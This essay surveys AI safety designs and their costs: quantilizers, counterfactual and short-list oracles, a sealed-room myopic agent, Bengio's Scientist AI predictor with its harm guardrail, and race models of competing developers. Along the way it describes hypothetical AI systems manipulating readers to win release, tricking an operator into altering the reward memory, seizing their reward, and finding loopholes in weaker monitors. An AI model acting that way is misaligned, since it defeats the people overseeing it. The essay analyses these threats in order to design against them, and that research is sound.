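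Suppose one in ten million of the traders' decisions causes a crash. With q = 0.01, at most one in 100,000 of the quantilizer's decisions will cause one. With q = 0.000001, the bound rises to one in ten, which offers hardly any protection.

The loss of performance depends on how the scores are distributed. If they are normally distributed, the top fraction q of actions has an average score φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean, where z is the cut-off and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. For q = 0.01, the cut-off is 2.33 and the height is 0.0267, so the average is 2.67. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

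| Fraction kept (q) | Average score, in standard deviations above the base mean | Maximum expected harm, as a multiple of the base level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 1,000,000 |

Moving from q = 0.01 to q = 0.000001 makes the bound ten thousand times weaker but less than doubles the gain over the mean score. On a scale like an IQ test's, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the two quantilizers would average about 140 and 174.

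The trade looks much worse if a few actions are far more valuable than the rest, as may be true of inventions. Suppose the share of actions worth more than x falls in proportion to 1/x². The top 1 per cent are then worth ten times the overall average, and the top millionth are worth a thousand times the average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore obtains only 1 per cent of the value obtained by one with q = 0.000001. The restriction loses little value in routine work, where the best solution is only somewhat better than a good one, but a lot in research.

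The inequality that limits harm also limits success. If human engineers find the right fix for a fault once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in 100. It can choose the fix reliably only if q is 0.0001 or less, which raises the limit on expected harm to at least 10,000 times that of the base distribution. Better search cannot avoid this loss, because it follows from the definition of a quantilizer. But the developer can reduce the loss, or "tax" in Christiano's terms, by building the base distribution from better examples of human work. If experts find the fix once in 100 attempts, q = 0.01 may be enough.

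Long tasks are another difficulty. Suppose a job has 50 steps and the quantilizer keeps the better half of the options at each step. Each choice can double an option's probability, so a particular sequence of 50 choices can become 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as likely. If the harm depends on the whole sequence, the bound is useless. The system could instead rank complete plans and keep the best 1 per cent, which restores the hundredfold bound but means it selects only once. If the scores of the 50 steps are independent and add up, selecting whole plans gains a little under half as much as selecting at every step.

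A quantilizer may need less computation than a stronger optimiser. A system that finds actions by drawing them from the base distribution needs about 100 draws to get one from the top 1 per cent, but about a million to get one from the top millionth. Loosening the bound to get a better score therefore makes the system less safe and, unless it has a more efficient way to search, also requires more computation.

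The safety claim depends on the base distribution being safe enough. Real human decisions may be, but a developer would probably train a model to imitate them, and the model might assign a probability of one in a million to a disastrous action that no trader would ever take. The bound then multiplies the model's error. It also gives little assurance where ordinary human behaviour already carries a serious risk.

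### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make the worst-case assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release and earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle would give such an answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The user asks about something that an automatic program can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle commits to an answer. In most cases, the system then shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero before showing the user the answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everybody, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. The program then waits until the share price is known and rewards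 the oracle according to its accuracy. The oracle therefore gains nothing by writing an answer that manipulates its readers.

The program can calculate the reward as −(F − o)², where F is the actual price and o is the oracle's answer. On average this equals

−(variance of F) − (expected value of F − o)².

Only erasures count, and the oracle can't change the variance when nobody reads its answer. It therefore does best by setting o to the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle still pursues reward, but the design makes that pursuit harmless. Scientist AI, a later proposal, is instead meant to be a predictor without goals.

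Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the network's forecast stayed hidden, company i made a profit of 26 − i. If the forecast became public, customers and investors reacted to it, and the profit became 70 per cent of 26 − i plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. With training, the error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but public forecasts remained wrong.

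An oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts could have been exactly right about the same company by announcing 10.5, since 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. The announcement would have become accurate by raising the profit. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate when, as here, a forecast changes the outcome. That loss seems necessary, because an oracle that benefits from taking its own influence into account also has a reason to use that influence.

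This loss is an advantage when the oracle is used for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future dangers want the predictions to prove false because somebody acted on them. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody heard the warning.

The erasures also cause a more direct loss. If a company asks 10,000 questions and the oracle erases 1 per cent of the answers, the company loses 100 answers and can read the other 9,900. But the oracle learns only from the 100 erased answers. If it needs 5,000 scored forecasts to become accurate, the company would have to ask 500,000 questions or hide every answer until training is complete.

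In the idealised model, erasures can be as rare as the owner likes, because the best answer is the same whether the chance of a reward is one in ten or one in a million. A real system would have to erase answers often enough to make honesty more rewarding than manipulation. Suppose a perfect answer earns a reward of 1 and the system erases one answer in 1,000, so that honesty has an expected reward of 0.001. If there is a 0.2 per cent chance that a manipulative answer would get a reader to tamper with the scoring program and award the full 1, manipulation has an expected reward of about 0.002, and the oracle would do better to manipulate its readers. Erasing one answer in 100 makes honesty about five times as rewarding as manipulation, but ten times as many answers are lost.

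The safety claim therefore depends on a scoring program that nobody can corrupt and on a shutdown that always comes before anyone reads the answer. The user also has to do without any answer that is erased, because if they put the same question to a second oracle, the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

The design also limits what a user can ask. Someone who asks whether a medical treatment will work has to test the treatment whenever the system erases the answer, because otherwise the oracle has no incentive to get it right. The design doesn't limit the length of an answer, however, and the system can score many forecasts from one erasure.

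*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so users never lose a real answer. Users instead depend on how well the system models a world in which nobody reads its answers, and there are no real erasures to check that model against.

### Choosing from a short list

The other design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the answers to a list that its owner believes to be safe. A choice among N answers conveys at most log₂ N bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit and a choice among 32 companies conveys at most five.

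For a list of N companies, the implicit question might be which one's shares will do best over the next week. The owner can set the reward at (N − r)/(N − 1), where r is the chosen company's final rank. The oracle earns 1 for choosing the best company, 0 for the worst, and 0.94 for the third best of 32. The owner can also reward answers that are hard to judge in isolation. To find out which research project is most likely to succeed, the owner can fund both the recommended project and a randomly chosen one, and base the reward on how much better the recommended one does. If the projects cost about the same, half the budget goes to the random project.

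The restriction makes long answers hard to get. Suppose the owner trusts any five-bit message but wants to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. Two oracles could each supply half. This is safe if the owner can verify the first half, give the reward and switch off the first oracle before running the second. If neither half can be checked without the other, the two oracles could each contribute part of a dangerous message, even though each half is harmless on its own. A page of text might contain 3,000 bits, so the owner would need 600 five-bit answers, each separately verifiable, and few pages of useful advice can be divided that way.

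For the payments company with the double charges, a five-bit oracle could choose among 32 corrections that engineers had already written. If the quality of those corrections is normally distributed, the best of 32 is on average 2.07 standard deviations better than a typical one. Ten bits would allow a choice among 1,024 corrections, and the best would average 3.25 standard deviations better than typical. One bit would allow a choice between two, and the better one would average only 0.56. Selection is therefore valuable even with very few bits, but the engineers have to write the corrections, which is most of the work the company wanted the AI to do.

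This example is also closely related to quantilizers. If the 32 corrections are random samples of the engineers' usual work, the chance that any given correction is chosen is at most 32 times its chance of appearing in a single sample, because it has to be on the list to be chosen. The expected harm is then at most 32 times the usual level. This bound holds even if the owner isn't certain that everything on the list is safe, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's own argument requires that certainty.

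The oracle must also care only about the reward for its current answer. If it cared about later rewards, it could give a series of answers that are individually safe but lead to its release when combined. Self-fulfilling answers are still possible, because people always read what the oracle chooses. If it names a share, investors may buy that share and make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. This excludes some of the most valuable commercial questions, such as which product a well-known company should publicly endorse.

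### Boxed myopic AI

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, let the system write freely but limit when it can earn rewards. Their boxed myopic artificial intelligence, or BoMAI, runs on a computer with no network connection, in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator reads its text on a screen, types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero. Each episode also has a time limit.

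The system chooses its words to maximise its reward in the current episode only. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until all the episode's rewards are final, so gaining money or influence outside can't increase the reward. Researchers have since tried to limit the planning of language models with a related method, myopic training.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a lifelong reward would eventually seize control of the reward and stop doing its task. Such an agent would earn more total reward than BoMAI but do less of the work its owner wanted. If they are right about unrestricted agents, BoMAI's restriction increases useful work at very high levels of ability. It might still reduce performance at lower levels, where an agent can't take over its own reward.

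The physical arrangement isn't quite enough, because the system acts on its beliefs, which may be false. It might believe that its reward is the number in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into having that memory altered once the operator has left the room. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the evidence equally well.

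Cohen and colleagues deal with this by giving a lower initial probability to models of the world that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. A model in which outside events can change the current reward should need more memory, because it has to track the outside world as well as the room. A model in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens can compute outside events between episodes, when memory use isn't penalized.

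One theorem shows that, in the limit, the system earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor would, with probability 1. The mentor chooses the system's actions in some episodes, and the system learns from the results. These episodes are more likely when the system expects to learn a lot from them, and their probability falls to zero over time. Cohen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that the system would do vastly better than the mentor. For example, it might infer from the operator's data how various cancer treatments work, even if the mentor knew little about cancer.

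According to the safety theorem, the probability that the system will eventually use only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches zero. In these models, the current reward never depends on outside events that the system's actions in the same episode caused. The theorem depends on the assumption that accurate but harmful models need more memory than the true one. To support this assumption, Cohen and colleagues found that programs scoring above the median on a public leaderboard for learning tasks used more memory in larger environments, but this is weak evidence for a claim about models of the entire world.

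A stricter memory penalty slows learning. Suppose an accurate model needs 30 more units of memory than a crude one, and each observation is twice as probable under the accurate model. If each unit halves a model's initial weight, the accurate model catches up after 30 observations. If each unit divides the weight by 1,024, it takes 300. The theorem about ability still holds, since it concerns only the limit, but a company would have to wait longer for a useful system. The theorems also don't guarantee safe behaviour while the system is still learning. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans outside, but their argument is informal.

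Nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it has to consider an enormous collection of models, for example one for every computable world, to guarantee that the true model is among them. Its performance therefore can't be measured against that of an actual agent. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers can later add the room and the episode limit to a practical system, with a new analysis of whether the safety argument still applies.

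These two features already determine which tasks would be difficult. The payments company could bring its code and error records into the room, and the operator could reward a convincing correction. But the operator would find out whether the double charges had stopped only after the episode was over. The system therefore has an incentive to find a correction that looks right to the operator, and correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognise it. This is a small problem for a mathematical proof, since a program can check it inside the room, and a large one for a new drug that needs a year of trials.

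Operators can partly make up for this over several episodes. If a proposal is wrong, they start the next episode knowing more about the problem and can ask for the best argument against a new proposal. Cohen and colleagues consider this trial and error acceptable because a system with no goals outside the room makes mistakes that people can survive. Each attempt still takes the time of everyone in the room, plus the time needed to test the last proposal outside.

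Designers could enlarge the room to include a laboratory, so the system could run experiments before its rewards became final. The system could then do more kinds of tasks, but more people and equipment would have to stay inside until the episode ended. If robots handled the equipment, the system would also resemble the confined genie that Bostrom doubted anyone could secure.

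## The case that a predictor without goals loses nothing

Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles and BoMAI all pursue a reward, and their designers give up answers, time or bandwidth to make that safe. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to train a system that has no goals, which would make most of those sacrifices unnecessary if it worked. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. Researchers could use it as a tool, and developers could use it to check the actions of agents they don't trust.

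Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build a predictor without goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues gave a formal argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous version. LawZero announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) and concluded that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety".

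In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect the restriction to reduce capability so little. They divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. A box limits affordances, and many capability bounds limit intelligence. Scientist AI also limits affordances, but it mainly restricts goals, and its designers want it to be as intelligent as possible.

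### From claims to probabilities

A language model learns to continue text that people wrote. Bengio thinks it picks up human drives such as self-preservation this way, and that later training on people's approval teaches it to please them. Scientist AI therefore starts by changing the training text. A program marks nearly every statement as a communication act, which records that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements count as facts. For example, the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record of this claim is true even though the claim is false.

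A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate the probability that one statement is true given others. Its target is a Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where y is the statement in question, x is the context, Dₙ is the fixed set of training records and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any data. The prior favours explanations with short descriptions. The Predictor's own estimate is Q(y | x). A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for the records, and the Predictor gives each a probability. Whenever somebody claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposals. The Predictor therefore has to judge claims even in fields such as psychology, where few verified facts exist.

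Suppose an engineer at the payments company asks whether a supplier's code, which retries failed payments, is causing the double charges. The Predictor starts with a 30 per cent probability that it is. The supplier has said that the code is safe, which it would say with 95 per cent probability if the code were sound and 80 per cent if it had a fault, because the supplier may not have noticed the fault. The statement therefore lowers the estimate only slightly, to 27 per cent. Then a test sends one payment through the code and records two charges. That result has a probability of 90 per cent if the code is faulty and 5 per cent if it is sound, so the odds rise by a factor of 18 and the estimate becomes 87 per cent. A hundred web pages that copied the supplier's statement would barely change the estimate, because people could have copied it whether or not it was true.

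In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio suggested that ordinary language models would repeat a falsehood if it appeared often enough in their training data. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that these models mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, but said they still absorb errors and prejudices that most people share. The improvement over existing models may therefore be smaller than the flat-Earth example suggests.

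### Releasing an answer

The 87 per cent does not go straight to the engineer. A scaffold first asks the Predictor how likely some designated harm H is if the scaffold releases the answer, and how likely it is if the scaffold withholds it. The scaffold then calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold),

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A negative result counts as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold gives no answer.

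Let H be an outage that stops all payments for an hour. An engineer who reads the answer will probably switch off the retry code, which might cause such an outage. If the Predictor estimates the risk of H at 0.3 per cent with the answer and 0.1 per cent without it, Δ is 1.1. The scaffold withholds the answer if α is 1 and releases it if α is 1.5.

If the rule withholds the answer, the company goes on charging customers twice. The rule doesn't count that harm because H covers only outages. Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious choice, and say that situations where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis. The rule is also stricter about rare harms than common ones. With α at 1, it blocks an answer that raises a risk from one in a million to three in a million, but allows one that raises a risk from 10 to 20 per cent. (The design caps extreme probabilities, so the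 smaller increase may not register.) No measure of the Predictor's accuracy includes these losses, because the Predictor can be right about the retry code even when the engineer never gets the answer.

Scientist AI can be more accurate than the older oracles when forecasts influence their own outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle did not account for the effect of its own announcements, so its public forecasts of company profits were wrong. Scientist AI's Predictor learns to predict what would happen if the system announced a given number, so the scaffold can search for a number that would prove correct once announced.

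Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if announced, as when voters trust a forecast so much that it decides the election. The scaffold then chooses among them by written rules, such as taking the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this puts the choice in the scaffold rather than the Predictor. The system still influences the election, but people can audit the rules it follows.

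### Training that ignores consequences

To keep the Predictor itself from acquiring goals, Bengio and colleagues require its training to be consequence-invariant. This means that the training objective, the network updates and the choice between saved versions must not depend on the real or expected effects of using the Predictor's answers.

Suppose the payments company has two versions of the Predictor. It may choose between them by how well they explain the training records, but not by how many complaints their answers led to, or even by how accurate their forecasts proved in use, because a forecaster can improve its record by making events more predictable. Bengio gives the extreme example of an oracle rewarded for all its future predictions, which might lie to obtain more computing power, or kill everybody because the world would then be easier to predict. The company may still record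 how events turned out and add this to the data for a later training run.

This restricts how developers train the Predictor, but not what it can predict. It can forecast that an announcement would start a bank run, as long as training never rewards it for starting or preventing one.

The formal definition relies on swapping futures. Let σ be a rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. If Qₜ is the Predictor after training step t, and σQₜ is the same Predictor with the futures rearranged, the training process ν must satisfy

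ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁).

Training that preferred one future to an equally likely one would violate this equation.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The system publishes a probability that the next move will be up, and any published probability between 25 and 75 per cent becomes the actual probability. A Predictor could steer the number towards 5 by announcing 75 per cent whenever the number is below 5 and 25 per cent whenever it is above. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this, because up and down are equally likely beforehand, so any upward pull at −3 must be matched by an equal downward pull at 3. But it could still steer the number towards 0, because that behaviour is symmetric around 0. The definition rules out preferences only between futures that are alike under the prior. The formal paper also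 leaves open exactly how this definition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training might produce a harmful Predictor by accident, even with no reward for causing harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. They measure the increase over the whole period of use, using the ideal posterior Pₙ because nobody knows the true probabilities.

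They group all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures the distance from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. The main theorem states that, at every step t,

νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. This is because the overall chance is an average of the chances in the different bands, and none of those exceeds the product of the two bounds. Showing that both bounds are small takes more argument.

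The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares this to winning at Go with random moves. If one move in 100 is good enough and a win takes 100 of them, the chance of winning is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The formal paper uses the example of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 healthy users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. To allow this, the chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1 per cent of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

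That number is tiny almost entirely because Bengio and colleagues assume, only for illustration, that errors are independent. A Predictor that misunderstands how flattery affects a vulnerable person might misjudge thousands of turns for that one reason. If 1 per cent of Predictors had this misunderstanding and it was enough to cause the harm, R would be at least 1 per cent. If the harm required ten unrelated misunderstandings, each equally common, the estimate would be 10⁻²⁰. An appendix to the paper counts the effective number of independent errors, which could be much smaller than the number of conversations.

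Go also shows why C matters. Random play almost never beats a good opponent, but training that rewarded winning produced AlphaGo. Bengio and colleagues argue that consequence-invariant training contains no comparable signal in favour of H. It could favour dangerous Predictors only by coincidence, for example if the networks that fit the records most easily also underestimated a particular harm. This is a good reason to expect C to be much smaller than under reinforcement learning, but it doesn't quantify C.

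Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a low estimate of R, but finding none would not confirm it. The accurate bands are especially hard to sample because a random network is almost never accurate.

The wider safety case also requires that the ideal posterior itself be safe behind the guardrail, which checking each answer separately does not ensure. If 500 answers each raise the log-odds of H by 0.01, every one passes a threshold of 1, but if the increases add up, they multiply the odds by about 148. The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, hazards that the data don't reveal, or interactions between several Predictors.

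### What "no trade-off" covers

LawZero's phrase could mean that a more accurate Predictor is safer, that the Predictor is as accurate as rival models, or that a system built on it is as useful as an agent. The formal paper argues that greater accuracy makes the Predictor safer. A developer worried about losing to a rival needs the other two claims to be true.

A Predictor trained until it matches the posterior exactly has no hidden aim, and it is safe if the guardrail is adequate. But the theorem gives the same bound for every level of loss, so it doesn't show that a fairly accurate Predictor is less likely to be dangerous than an inaccurate one. The paper adds a plausible reason to expect that greater accuracy reduces the danger: coordinated mistakes about harm increase the loss. But the increase may be slight. If questions about harm make up 0.1 per cent of the training weight and the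 loss on each is at most 1, getting all of them wrong adds no more than 0.001 to the average. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give such questions substantial weight.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues claimed that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer and more accurate, whereas it tends to make current systems more prone to deception. If so, the safety problem would shrink as systems improve, unlike the relative burden of requiring human approval.

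### Accuracy compared with rival models

According to the formal paper, the Predictor can match a language model. Marking a sentence as a claim removes no information, and developers can also ask for the probability of a statement such as "the next word in this document is *bank*". The answers for every possible word together reproduce a language model's predictions. A Predictor close enough to its target would therefore retain what a language model learns from the same text.

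Bengio and colleagues call this an engineering requirement and do not test it. It concerns what a finished Predictor could represent, not how much data and computation its training needs. The accuracy argument also assumes that training converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, and that factual statements keep their intended meaning in fields with few verified facts. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that these meanings drift.

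Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than a standard model trained with the same data and computation. Its Predictor evaluates each step of an explanation, somewhat as a mathematician checks a proof, and causal explanations should still hold when circumstances change. Wiblin was sceptical, because AI companies would presumably have invested more if the method gave better results. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods. That may be right, but the expected advantage still has no experimental support.

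The known disadvantages are mostly in development. The guarantee requires training from a random start, so a developer can't get it by converting an existing language model. Bengio expects a full-scale training run to cost about as much as an ordinary one, because the raw data and network designs can be the same. A company that trains an equally capable Predictor to monitor its agent needs roughly twice the computation, a development tax of about 100 per cent. Bengio suggested in an interview that a guardrail might need less computation because it specialises in predicting harm, but he also warned that an agent could find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself. A guardrail trained with less computation may therefore be less safe.

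LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by then and was negotiating with governments for more, but Bengio thought a full-scale model would cost billions. In the summary accompanying the interview, Wiblin reports that critics worry Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. In Kokotajlo's terms, it may be competitive on performance and cost but not on date.

LawZero plans to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch with the Scientist AI objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to retrain larger existing models with that objective, giving up the mathematical guarantee, and measure whether deception falls without a loss of ability. In preliminary work, its researchers found that even a little further training on any data lowered the test scores of most open models. Bengio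 suspects that the developers had tuned those models to the tests. A fair trial would therefore need a control group of models given the same amount of ordinary training, or the drop could be wrongly blamed on the new objective.

The formal paper specifies what the program that marks up the text must do, but provides no working version of it and no results from a trained Predictor. LawZero's research page lists one experiment, in which existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters detected artificial disturbances to their internal activity, often perfectly. This result is relevant to whether models can recognise that they are in training, but not to whether Scientist AI performs as well as its rivals.

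### Designing experiments from probabilities

Gwern's argument that systems learn faster when they choose their own data seems to apply directly to a Predictor trained on fixed records. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 proposal, makes the stronger objection that a system that never acts can't learn how the world works without causal assumptions, because correlations alone can't reveal causes. It concludes that Bengio's team will always trail laboratories that let their AI explore. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe what causes what. Another objection in the comments was that such a system would only index what people already know.

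A Predictor can learn about cause and effect from the experiments in its records, a possibility the stronger objection leaves out. When doctors give a drug to randomly chosen patients and publish the results, a reader can draw causal conclusions without treating anybody. A Predictor trained on such results still cannot choose or run the next trial.

Bengio's answer is that good predictions are enough to choose it. The expected information gain of an experiment is

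H(result) − Σ P(theory) × H(result | theory),

where H here stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally probable. One gives a certain drug a 90 per cent chance of working in a test, and the other gives it 10 per cent. The test has an expected gain of 0.53 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to decide between the theories. If the theories give a different drug chances of 60 and 40 per cent, testing that drug yields only 0.03 bits. A researcher or a scaffold can make this comparison with the Predictor's probabilities and use the guardrail to reject experiments that might hurt people. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, the Predictor left to itself would simply average over the two theories, with no drive to find out which is right.

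This reply largely answers Gwern's point about choosing informative data. A scaffold could use the Predictor to pick each question, so it could need about as few answers as an active learner. Somebody still has to run each experiment, and the result reaches the Predictor either in the next query or in a later training run. The resulting delay may be negligible compared with a month-long drug trial but considerable compared with a fast computer simulation.

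The reply is less convincing for practical skills. Wiblin asked whether a Predictor would be any good at tasks like navigating a website, which earlier language models did badly despite their knowledge. Bengio said it could learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next. But those records may contain little about how to recover from mistakes that only a system built on the Predictor would make. Practice would provide that experience. Consequence invariance lets developers add the results of practice to the data for the next training run, but never lets them use success as a reward. The Predictor therefore has to improve in batches, and only experiments can show how far it would fall behind an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

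### Building an agent on the Predictor

A Predictor that only returns probabilities doesn't write the correction for the double charges, so something else has to propose it. Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest that a public version accept only factual questions and refuse questions about how agents would behave. The engineer could then ask whether a given change would work, but not what an expert programmer would do.

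A scaffold can recover much of this usefulness by becoming an agent. It uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm, then carries out the best action that passes the guardrail. It could do this without waiting for a person, avoiding the delay that Gwern's economic argument is based on. But the safety theorem covers only the Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave agents built on it to later work.

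An agent is harder to make safe partly because it searches. If a guardrail wrongly approves one in every 1,000 harmful actions, and a scaffold tries 1,000 different harmful actions, the chance that at least one passes is 63 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. Bengio plans to have one network propose and judge actions, estimate its own uncertainty, and avoid optimising where the guardrail is unsure. He told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics would guarantee this agent's safety. Like a quantilizer, the agent would give up some high-scoring actions because they are unfamiliar, which could be a drawback in research.

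The nearer-term use is to have the Predictor screen actions proposed by an existing agent. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates whether the patch will repair the weakness, interrupt an essential service or create another weakness. The system then allows the patch, asks for more checks, refers it to a person or blocks it. They present the Predictor as one of several safeguards, including limits on access and independent monitoring.

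In this arrangement the agent keeps all its skill, and the only losses are the expense of running the second model and the harmless actions it stops. If an agent proposes 10,000 harmless patches and the Predictor flags 2 per cent of them, an engineer has to review 200. At ten minutes each, that takes about 33 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours to review them all.

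## Models of competition between safer and less safe developers

A company can afford to have an engineer spend 33 hours reviewing flagged patches if its competitors have the same expense, or if its customers will pay for safer software. Otherwise it may lose business to a company that skips the review. Economists and philosophers have built models of this problem, in which each developer chooses its level of safety while its rivals do the same. Most of these models don't distinguish between boxes, oracles and planning limits. They treat safety as something that costs money or reduces speed or performance, and calculate how much of it developers will still choose.

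### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that many later ones build on. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

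A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ, the range in capability, is 10, that makes up for only a tenth of the range. If μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team that takes all of them. The alignment tax in this model is therefore 1/μ, the score a team gives up for full safety divided by the range in capability.

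Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

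s = μ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. Full safety therefore survives competition as long as the tax, 1/μ, is no more than 1/(en). Two bitter rivals (e = 1) will take every precaution if this costs up to half the range in capability, but five will do so only if it costs up to a fifth.

The result changes if every team knows every capability. Suppose the best team leads the second by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can win by cutting its safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). The second team therefore does better by cutting its safety when s is greater than Δ/e, so a leader that is barely ahead has to give up nearly all its precautions to prevent this.

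The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that full safety costs half the range in capability:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

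Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge increases the danger. That result depends on every team choosing its safety level once, without being able to react to the others. In later models that allow reactions, knowledge tends to reduce the danger.

### What cheaper computing does to risk

In *Racing to the Precipice*, capability is a matter of luck. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy it. Each developer buys computing power and spends an amount Xₚ on performance and Xₛ on safety. These produce performance p and safety s:

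p = B Xₚ^β and s = A Xₛ^α p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β measure how quickly the results of each kind of spending grow as spending rises, while A and B are constants. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance while safety spending stays the same halves s. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all the developers' performance, and a disaster harms everyone.

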